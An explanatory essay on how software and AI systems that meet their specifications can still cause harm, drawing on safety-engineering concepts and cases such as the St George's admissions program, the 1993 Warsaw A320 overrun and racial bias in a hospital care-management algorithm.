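# How AI systems that work as intended can still cause harm

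## What "working as intended" means

An AI system can run without faults, score well on its tests, do the job its makers built it for, and still harm people. The harm may come from something the makers left out of their instructions, from where people use the system, or from the number of people it deals with. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from engineers in aerospace and the chemical industry, who met it in older machinery.

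An early case involved a hand-written program without machine learning. Dr Franglen of St George's Hospital Medical School in London wrote it to reduce the work of deciding which applicants to interview, and the hope was that it would also make selection more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes how Franglen modelled the program on the staff's own choices and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all of the initial selection. The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program marked them down too. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview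 purely because of their sex or race. The Commission for Racial Equality published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988).

Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already there. They were right about where the bias came from, which is also why a more accurate program would not have helped. Franglen judged the program by its agreement with the panel, so a program that agreed perfectly would have reproduced all of the panel's prejudice. Cases like this support the modest thesis that correct functioning is necessary but not sufficient for safety.

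### Three senses of "works"

A developer who reports that a system works may be talking about the code, about the model or about the purpose.

Code works if it meets its specification. *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008), a chapter of a software-testing textbook, calls a program correct only if it is consistent with its specification in all circumstances, a standard that programs with nontrivial specifications almost never reach. Tests cannot establish correctness, because passing them shows only that a program met its specification in the cases tried. A function that adds two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and trying them all at a rate of a billion per second would take nearly six centuries. (The example comes from the chapter, which gives the time as 30,000 years, an arithmetic error that does not affect the point.)

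A machine-learning model is a set of numbers that a training procedure fits to examples, and nobody writes down what it should do with each possible photograph. People usually say a model works when it scores well on a metric, such as the share of test cases it classifies correctly. According to the US National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify correct functioning for such a component. That specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. A metric is also an average, so a model can meet its target and still make an error that injures someone. If the makers set a target of 99% and the model reaches it, they have accepted that it gets one case in a hundred wrong.

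The broadest claim is that a system does what its makers hoped. St George's wanted less work and more consistency, and the program took over the whole first sift. "What its makers hoped" has to mean the purpose they built the system for. Hardly any maker hopes to hurt the public, so if the phrase covered all their hopes, a system that harmed someone could never count as working, and the thesis would be false by definition.

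With that limit, the thesis applies whether "working as intended" describes the code, the model or the purpose. A system can meet its specification, score well on its metric, do what its makers wanted, and still treat people unfairly, as the St George's program seems to have done.

The thesis does not cover deliberate harm, misuse or attacks. An admissions office that wrote a program to keep women out would be discriminating deliberately, whether or not the software ran correctly. Someone who uses a sound chatbot to write fraudulent letters is misusing it. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives an example of an attack in which researchers put stickers on a stop sign so that a vision model read it as a speed limit. Fog that blurs the same sign, by contrast, is an ordinary driving condition. Crashes and bugs are also excluded, because they don't test whether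 a system that works as intended can cause harm. Some cases are harder to classify. Some staff at St George's knew of the bias and did not report it, which makes it hard to call the school's conduct unintended from the day they knew.

Engineers use the word "failure" narrowly. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson, an MIT professor of aeronautics, writes that a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, which its requirements define. A component that meets its requirements has not failed, even if its behaviour is undesirable in the larger system, and Leveson built a theory of accidents on this point. A sceptic may still say that a system which wrongs people has failed, whatever its test results, because its specification was bad. But the sceptic would still have to explain why no part of the system broke, and why more testing against the same specification would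 not have exposed the harm.

### The basic terms

Engineers use the following terms more strictly than everyday speech does. The examples concern an invented robot that delivers parcels along pavements.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need to be true in the world once the system is in use | Parcels arrive, and everyone else can still use the pavement |
| Specification | What the makers tell the system itself to do, as code, rules, a training objective or a metric | Stop whenever the camera model reports a person within two metres |
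| Verification | A check that the system meets its specification | On a test track, the robot stops each time the model reports a person |
| Validation | A check that the system meets the need behind the specification | Observers on a busy street note whether the robot gets in anyone's way |
| Reliability | Performing the specified function without failure | The robot makes a thousand trips without a breakdown |
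| Safety | The absence of unacceptable harm | The thousand trips injure nobody |
| Hazard | A state of the whole system that leads to harm under bad enough conditions | The robot is moving fast and has not recognised a pedestrian |

Pezzè and Young point out that a specification describes one proposed solution to a problem, and the proposal may not solve it. The robot in the table could obey its stopping rule exactly and, at rush hour, block the pavement by standing still in a crowd. Pezzè and Young call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification and useful if it meets its actual goals, so this robot would be dependable but not very useful.

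Verification compares two descriptions, and a precise enough specification settles whether a given behaviour is acceptable. Validation takes judgement because it compares a description with what people need, and reasonable people can disagree about the outcome. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, quotes an international standard that ties validation to "a specific intended use". On that wording, evidence that a system suits one use does not by itself show that it suits another. Confusingly, machine-learning practitioners use "validation set" to mean examples held back from training to compare and tune models. In the table's terms, testing on these examples is closer to verification, because it checks a model against a metric without checking whether the metric is the right one.

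A system can also be reliable but unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that very reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. She also mentions a driver who brakes too late to stop safely, even though the brakes work as designed.

A hazard differs from both a failure and an accident. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of training slides on a hazard analysis method, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions. The speeding robot in the Carnegie Mellon chapter is in a hazardous state even if the pedestrian steps aside. It may have reached that state because a brake broke, or because its detection model made one of its expected misses while every part was working.

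The word "necessary" in the thesis needs some care, because Leveson denies that safety requires reliability. One of her examples, which the Carnegie Mellon chapter retells, is a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it does so at a higher pressure and more violently. Thinner walls and a valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs may protect people better. NIST, on the other hand, treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a safe system can contain unreliable parts but still needs something that works when they fail, such as the valve in the tank. Correct functioning is therefore necessary in the parts on which safety depends. For AI, the Carnegie Mellon chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and designing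 the rest of the product accordingly.

### Who builds and runs a system

Turning raw data into a decision about a person involves four roles. A data collector gathers and labels examples, then hands over the dataset. A trainer fits a model to the dataset and passes on the model with its test scores. An integrator builds the model into a product, decides details such as the score at which it raises an alarm, and provides instructions for use. An operator runs the product on real cases and makes or advises on a decision that affects someone.

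Each handover can lose something the next party needs. The National Academies describe how a missing or badly placed box around an object in a training image can damage the performance of the model trained on it, so the data collector's mistake becomes a flaw in the trainer's product. They also describe medical imaging systems that learned from a university hospital's patients but went into use at hospitals serving quite different people, such as military veterans or rural communities. Training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones, so error rates rise where those rare cases are common. The trainer's test score was accurate for the first hospital, but the operator can't use it to predict how well the system will work in the second.

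People in different roles also focus on different things. *Responsible Engineering*, another chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook, gives the hypothetical example of a data scientist who adjusts a model's training objective to get more ad clicks. The task is narrow and its goal is clear, but the change may promote content that contributes to depression among teenagers the data scientist never meets.

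One organisation can fill several roles. St George's effectively filled all four, using its own panel's gradings as the data, but many of its staff still did not know what the program contained. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended that everyone involved in computer-aided selection should find out what the program does, and that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.

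### How the argument reached AI engineering

The argument took shape in the American missile programmes of the 1950s. Leveson's *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts that each engineer on the Atlas and Titan missiles was responsible for the reliability of his own component, and many problems at the interfaces between components went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within eighteen months of the fleet becoming operational. The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so with unmanned missiles. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) cites an Air Force manual on how one silo was lost. The designers of its lift had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to the surface, but had not considered that a crew would have to lower the fuelled missile again if it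 was not launched in a war. On the first attempt to lower one, the drive failed in the last five feet. The Air Force published the first military specification on system safety in 1962, and a standard for the whole Defense Department followed in 1969. Chemical engineers developed a related practice separately. The British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which specialists from several disciplines go through a plant's design looking for ways the process could deviate from it. TU Delft dates the method to 1963. Courses for outsiders began only in 1974, shortly after the disaster at the Flixborough chemical plant, and SCI's *Safety first* (2016) recalls that the first one was fully booked.

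In computing, the question came up in the 1990s as a matter of ethics. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) distinguished bias that a computer system inherits from society, bias that arises from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only in use, according to a summary in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Nissenbaum also warned that computing was eroding accountability. From about 2016, machine-learning researchers pursued much the same concern under the name of fairness, using statistical measures of how a model treats different groups. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) connects their debates to an older tradition of designing technology around human values. Textbooks now teach the subject as engineering. The chapter *Responsible Engineering*, in a Harvard textbook on machine-learning systems, uses the terms defined above. According to the chapter,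 a system can pass verification and fail validation, and engineers should diagnose, measure and fix the resulting harm as rigorously as they would a drop in speed or accuracy. The chapter's opening question presupposes that a system which does exactly what it was told is "often the most dangerous", but individual cases cannot settle how often this is true. In *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026) treat validation itself as a field of study and present algorithms for validating decision-making systems in settings from aviation to health care.

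## How accidents happen when no part has failed

At a chemical plant in England, a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave its settings as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signalled that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and held its settings. By coincidence, the reactor had just received its catalyst and the computer had only begun to turn up the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

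Leveson points out in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that every component, including the software, worked as specified. More dependable versions of the same parts would have produced the same release. She calls this a component-interaction accident, which arises from the way working parts affect one another. In a component-failure accident, at least one part breaks or stops doing its job.

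The two kinds of accident need different remedies. If a pump fails on one day in a thousand, two pumps that fail independently will both be out on only one day in a million. Duplication doesn't protect against a bad instruction, because a second computer running the same program would also have held the water flow down. Writing a second, different program has its own risks. Leveson cites a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. All the software problems found in flight tests were in the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

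### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Reliability concerns the specification and safety concerns harm, and Leveson argues that neither implies the other.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was reliable but unsafe. Its software engineers had learned that a signal from the landing legs meant touchdown, so they wrote the program to cut the descent engines when it received one. But legs of that design also normally sent spurious signals as they unfolded during descent. According to Leveson's slides, *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. The slides describe a similar conflict on the Boeing 787. One unit ran the fans that cleared battery smoke from the aircraft, and another shut down electronics, including the ventilation, when battery voltage fell. A burning battery produced smoke and lost voltage, so the ventilation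 shut down and the smoke could not be cleared, even though the software met all its requirements.

A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks can be unreliable but safe. If the circuit breaks every week, trains run late but do not collide. People can also be unreliable but safe. Leveson notes that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that did not fit the situation, and that following the procedures contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States.

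A whole system, like a single part, can be reliable and still be unsafe. Leveson separates an organisation's mission from the constraints on how it may pursue it. In her example, a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material fulfils its mission but breaks a constraint. Constraints can also conflict. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

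Leveson goes further in a column for Communications of the ACM, writing that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She has examined hundreds of such accidents over 40 years and found none in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is strong testimony, but it depends on how she classifies cases, since she traces apparent errors in program logic back to inadequate requirements. The software engineer Michael Jackson put the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, among the failures caused by fairly straightforward programming errors.

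### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave gave a precise account of how a correct program can produce a bad result. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as control and the refinement of requirements. They published their framework in 1997 as *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. Its core is one line:

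D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition people want to hold in the world. S is the specification, which describes only what the machine shares with the world, namely the signals it reads and the switches it sets. D is the set of domain assumptions, the facts about the world that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson writes E, for environment.) The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by logic alone.

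*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The requirement is that the car comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. The machine cannot observe the car directly, so it relies on facts about the equipment. A sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can then simply be to run the motor upwards until the sensor switches on, then switch the motor off. The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

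Suppose the brake wears and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops. The machine does what it did before, but the car stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and people trip over the edge. The program still satisfies S, and the deduction from D and S to R is still valid. But D is now false, so we can no longer use the deduction to predict where this lift will stop.

*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) teaches the line as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". A programmer can verify the program against S without knowing anything about lifts, but validation requires finding out whether D is true. Jackson gives two reasons why this is hard. First, any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. Second, installing a machine changes its surroundings, so D has to describe the world as it will be afterwards, including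 habits people have not yet formed.

### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw in heavy rain. The plane's control software did not use machine learning. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) reconstructs the landing second by second.

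An A320 slows down after landing with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift, which presses the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers or reversers could cause a crash if they opened fully in flight, so the aircraft's logic kept them locked until its sensors indicated a landing. The reversers unlocked only when each main landing gear carried at least 6.3 tonnes. The spoilers unlocked under the same condition, or when the wheels on both main gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which also required the wheels to be turning.

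| | Statement | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R | Spoilers and reversers are available whenever the aircraft is on the ground, and never in the air | Not met for about nine seconds |
| S | Unlock them when the load or wheel-speed conditions hold, and otherwise keep them locked | Met throughout |
| D | An aircraft on the ground loads both main gears and spins their wheels, and an aircraft in the air does neither | The half about the ground was false |

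The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and flew faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower reported a light wind from ahead and to the right. By touchdown the wind had shifted, giving a tailwind of about 18 knots, well over the aircraft's limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so the right gear touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left gear came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In those nine seconds the crew set the reverser levers to full and tried the wheel brakes, but neither worked, and the crew had no way to override the lock.

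Leyman (1996) calculated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that the braking sequence would have started about four seconds late even if the wings had been level. He estimated that at touchdown speed the wings still held up 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft weighing about 59, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels when the two landing gears needed 12.6 between them. Wheel speed could not unlock the spoilers either, because the left wheels were in the air and the right ones were probably aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water without spinning up).

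Once both landing gears were on the runway, the spoilers took two seconds to open fully, the wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working, and the thrust reversers took five seconds to reach full power. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. The training captain and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

Carnegie Mellon's course slides use the accident to teach the same formula, but they simplify the accident to a single assumption, that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is on the ground. That assumption failed on the wet runway. According to the investigators, the reversers depended on weight, not wheel speed, so they would have stayed locked even on a dry runway while the left gear was in the air.

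The Main Commission named the crew's incorrect decisions as the cause. It added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes, and that the manual contained too little about how extra speed lengthens a landing. Leyman's figures make it hard to single out one cause. He calculated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop that day. The later A330 and A340 unlocked their brakes when one main gear and the nose gear were down, and that rule alone would have cut the distance to 2,745 metres, just short of the runway's end. Keeping speed and tailwind within the manual's limits would have cut it to 2,225 metres, and avoiding aquaplaning would have cut it to about 2,350 metres. Leyman had past connections with Airbus and estimated some of his inputs, but his model came within two metres of the point where the aircraft had slowed to 70 knots.

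### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) treats safety as a set of constraints that someone or something has to enforce, such as "the pressure in the reactor must never exceed this value". An accident happens when the system's controls do not enforce one of these constraints, whether or not a part broke. Leveson offers STAMP as an alternative to explaining an accident as a chain of events. Investigators often trace such a chain until they reach somebody to blame, and she objects that they are choosing both where to stop and which events to include.

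*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the basic unit as a feedback loop. A controller, human or automatic, issues control actions to a physical process. Sensors send back information about the state of the process, which the controller uses to update its process model, its current picture of what is happening (in a person, a mental model). The controller uses this model to choose its next action. If the model is wrong, a controller that follows its rules perfectly will choose actions that fit the model rather than the actual situation. It can omit an action that safety requires, take an unsafe one, act too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

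At Warsaw, the controller was the braking logic, the control action was unlocking the spoilers and reversers, and the feedback came from the landing gear. For nine seconds after the aircraft touched the runway, the process model still represented it as airborne. Jackson's D and Leveson's process model overlap here, since D contains the rule for inferring from the gear reading whether the aircraft is on the ground. The crew's mental model was also wrong. The bounce of the right gear led them to believe that both gears were down, and they did not act on cockpit displays that showed the tailwind.

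STAMP also covers the organisations around the machine. The tower was working from delayed wind data, and the published airport information did not mention the embankment. Blaming "pilot error" leaves out both of these gaps in control. Leveson calls safety an emergent property because it depends on how the parts interact. An engineer who looks at a valve on its own can estimate how reliable it is but can't tell whether the plant is safe.

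*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the model to AI. In 2016 a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car, running on Autopilot, drove into a lorry crossing the road. US investigators found that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". Tesla relied on drivers to stay alert, but the investigators found that Autopilot's design let them disengage for long periods. Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that the authorities' understanding of the process left out how a false accusation harms a family, so nothing in the system could guard against that harm. The Dutch case is weaker evidence about systems that work as intended, because Dobbe considers some of the inputs illegitimate from the start.

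One reservation about STAMP is that almost any accident can be described afterward as a failure of control. A better test of the model is whether engineers who use it find hazards in advance that other methods miss. STPA, the procedure for finding hazards that Leveson based on STAMP, makes this test possible.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Leveson assumes that engineers can usually design out unsafe interactions, but the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted this. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, he developed what became known as Normal Accident Theory, which *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises and criticises. The theory considers two properties of a technology. Interactive complexity is the potential for its parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot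 quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow argued that when both are high, some accidents are inevitable, and in that sense normal. He concluded that nobody should build such a system if those accidents could be catastrophic.

Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

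Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations and studied them on aircraft carriers and in US air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the low accident rate to leaders who give safety and performance equal priority, a culture of reliability that lets people act locally within central rules, constant learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

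Dulac and colleagues criticise both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. They argue that air traffic control is not a counterexample to Perrow, because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The high-reliability researchers themselves described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which is the opposite of interactive complexity. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew at any time with more than 3,000 waivers for potential problems that nobody had fully resolved. Dulac and colleagues also argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, although engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling.

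Leveson co-wrote this critique, which ends by recommending her own approach, but its point about air traffic control doesn't depend on that approach. The point also exposes a weakness in Perrow's theory, which risks being true by definition if every complex system with a good record turns out on inspection to be loosely coupled. The theory is more useful for its advice to leave people time and room to correct a mistake, which both sides' evidence supports, and which the English reactor barely allowed once the catalyst was in.

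### When the specification comes from data

The rule that failed at Warsaw was at least readable, so an engineer could look at "6.3 tonnes on each gear" and ask whether an aircraft might ever be on the ground with less. The investigators could then ask the manufacturer to consider an emergency override for that rule.

Suppose instead that engineers had trained a model to recognise landings from the sensor recordings of past flights. Training would adjust the model's parameters θ to make the average error over n recorded examples small:

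minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a set of sensor readings, yᵢ is the correct answer for it ("ground" or "air"), and f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer. The expression has no term for rain, crosswinds or worn tyres. If one-wheel landings on a flooded runway were rare in the recordings, the model could score 99.9% and still keep the spoilers locked at Warsaw. To conclude from that score that the system meets the requirement, the engineers would have to assume that future landings resemble the recorded ones in every respect that affects the model's output. That assumption is their D, and they cannot check it line by line because they do not know which respects those are. They would also have to assume that yᵢ records what people care about, which is doubtful when yᵢ is only a proxy.

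*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same problem. Designers often leave their assumptions about the operating context implicit, for instance in their choice of training data, and nobody can test a model against changes of context until someone has defined the context it should work in. At Warsaw, engineers would have had to list a wet runway with one wheel down as a condition before testing began. In *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) study two places where engineers can make some of these assumptions explicit, in requirements on the data and in monitors that check the system while it runs.

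Learned models differ from older software in degree. Airbus's engineers did not foresee every way to land an aircraft either, and a model trained on a wide enough range of landings might have handled Warsaw better than their rule did. But a reviewer can question an explicit rule directly, which is harder with a learned model because there are only examples and scores to go on.

A system that learns from its own results can also make its assumptions false. Dobbe describes models that predict where crime will occur. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, whatever technical fairness measures the developers apply to the predictions. Those arrests can then become training data for the next model.

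## How a system can meet its objective and miss its purpose

A learned model's specification comes from examples, and someone has to decide what those examples record. Hospitals have no record of how much a patient would gain from a nurse's attention, and courts have no record of every crime a defendant commits. Developers therefore train the model on a proxy they can measure, such as medical bills or later arrests. A model can predict the proxy very accurately and still serve its purpose badly.

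### From purpose to decision

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to help choose who gets them. Developers and hospitals make several decisions to turn the programme's purpose into a way of choosing patients, and each decision can leave out part of that purpose.

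The programme's purpose is to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how patients fare in the programme and how they would have fared outside it, and nobody can observe both. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes how hospitals get round this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. That assumption may be wrong for someone whose illness nursing care can't slow, or for someone less ill whom a weekly phone call would keep out of hospital.

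Developers then have to turn need into a measurable target. No single number captures every dimension of health, so they choose between imperfect substitutes such as the number of chronic conditions, the number of emergency visits or the money spent on care. Spending is the easiest to find because insurers record every claim, but it leaves out untreated illness.

Labels are the target values recorded in the training data, and they can be wrong even when the target is a good one. If the target is the number of chronic conditions a patient has, the label is the number that doctors have diagnosed. A patient who can't get time off work to see a doctor will look healthier in the data than they are.

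The loss function is the measure of error that training minimizes, and it determines how much each kind of mistake counts. Squared error, a common choice, penalizes a prediction that is $1,000 too high as much as one that is $1,000 too low. For the hospital, a prediction that is too high may waste some of a nurse's time, while one that is too low may leave a sick patient without help.

A decision threshold turns scores into choices. A hospital with room for 3% of its patients may take everyone above the 97th percentile. Its budget then determines the threshold, and the patients just below it may be as ill as those just above. Each of these steps adds to the assumptions about the world, which are D in Jackson's formula.

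### Perfect prediction and an unfair ranking

Suppose that two equally sick groups, A and B, have ten patients each. In each group, one patient needs care worth $1,000 a year, another needs $2,000, and so on up to $10,000. Patients in group A get all the care they need, but patients in group B get only 70% of it. A hospital has six places in its programme and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted costs. Its model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

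| Rank by cost | Group | Care needed | Cost | Gets a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 2 | A | $9,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| 3 | A | $8,000 | $8,000 | Yes |
| 4= | A | $7,000 | $7,000 | Yes |
| 4= | B | $10,000 | $7,000 | Yes |
| 6 | B | $9,000 | $6,300 | Yes |
| 7 | A | $6,000 | $6,000 | No |
| 8 | B | $8,000 | $5,600 | No |

Ranking patients by need would give each group three places, but ranking them by cost gives four to group A and two to group B. A patient who needs $7,000 of care gets a place ahead of one who needs $8,000. If there were only three places, group A would get all of them. At any given predicted cost, a patient in group B is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as sick as a patient in group A. The model already predicts cost without error, so more data or a better training method cannot improve the ranking.

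A less accurate model would do better. A model that could see how ill each patient is, but not the patient's group or past costs, would have a best guess of 0.85n for someone who needs n dollars of care, the average of n and 0.7n. Each prediction would be wrong by 15% of the patient's need, but the ranking would follow need exactly, and each group would get three places.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Suppose a model already uses some information X, and that among people with the same X, a higher value of another item, Z, goes with a higher value of the proxy but with a lower value of the true outcome or no difference in it. Adding Z to the model then improves its predictions of the proxy and worsens its predictions of the true outcome, at least when the predictions are linear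 in Z.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model will therefore make it better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime, provided that neighbourhood has little bearing on crime. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony arrests from one large American county. They had to simulate the true offending because nobody can observe it, and the model that included neighbourhood predicted crime better whenever they assumed a strong enough link between the two. The conclusion for any real place therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test with the arrest data.

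More information generally helps when the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, because such errors average out. Group B's missing care, however, is a systematic error that recurs for every patient in the group, so a good model will learn it as accurately as any other pattern.

### The care-management algorithm

The example of the two groups simplifies what Obermeyer and colleagues found in Impact Pro, an algorithm that Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sold to hospitals. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

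Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, along with patients' later health records, which outside researchers can rarely get. Their main sample, from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, covered 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care-management programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

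Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The algorithm was nevertheless accurate at its task, which was to predict each patient's total medical costs for the coming year. In the top 5% of predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, they were $5,147 and $4,995. Checking the predictions against actual costs would therefore have shown little difference between the groups.

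The bias arose because the link between illness and spending differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but used more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and mistrust of the health system. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent the bias, because the costs it predicted reflected unequal care. The researchers conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

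To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure relies on hindsight, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was predicting.

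A second experiment gives a better idea of what developers could achieve in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the label, and tested each on the third of the data they had held back. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The percentages are for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
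|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified patients who were both expensive and ill, so a developer could have defended any of the labels. But the share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with one label as with another.

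Avoidable cost would have been a better label than total cost even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, and it would have put more Black patients in the top group. The best defence of the cost label is that hospitals run care-management programmes partly to save money, but the programmes do this mainly by preventing emergencies, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. The label was also standard in the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

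Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but changed the outcome very little. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (P = 0.83), although the paper describes it as a small correction by doctors. If doctors had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

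When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

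On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it, as the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company replied that the research had confirmed its cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but it addressed verification, and the regulators had asked about validation. Ordinary validity checks might also have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that they would have approved cost because it is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

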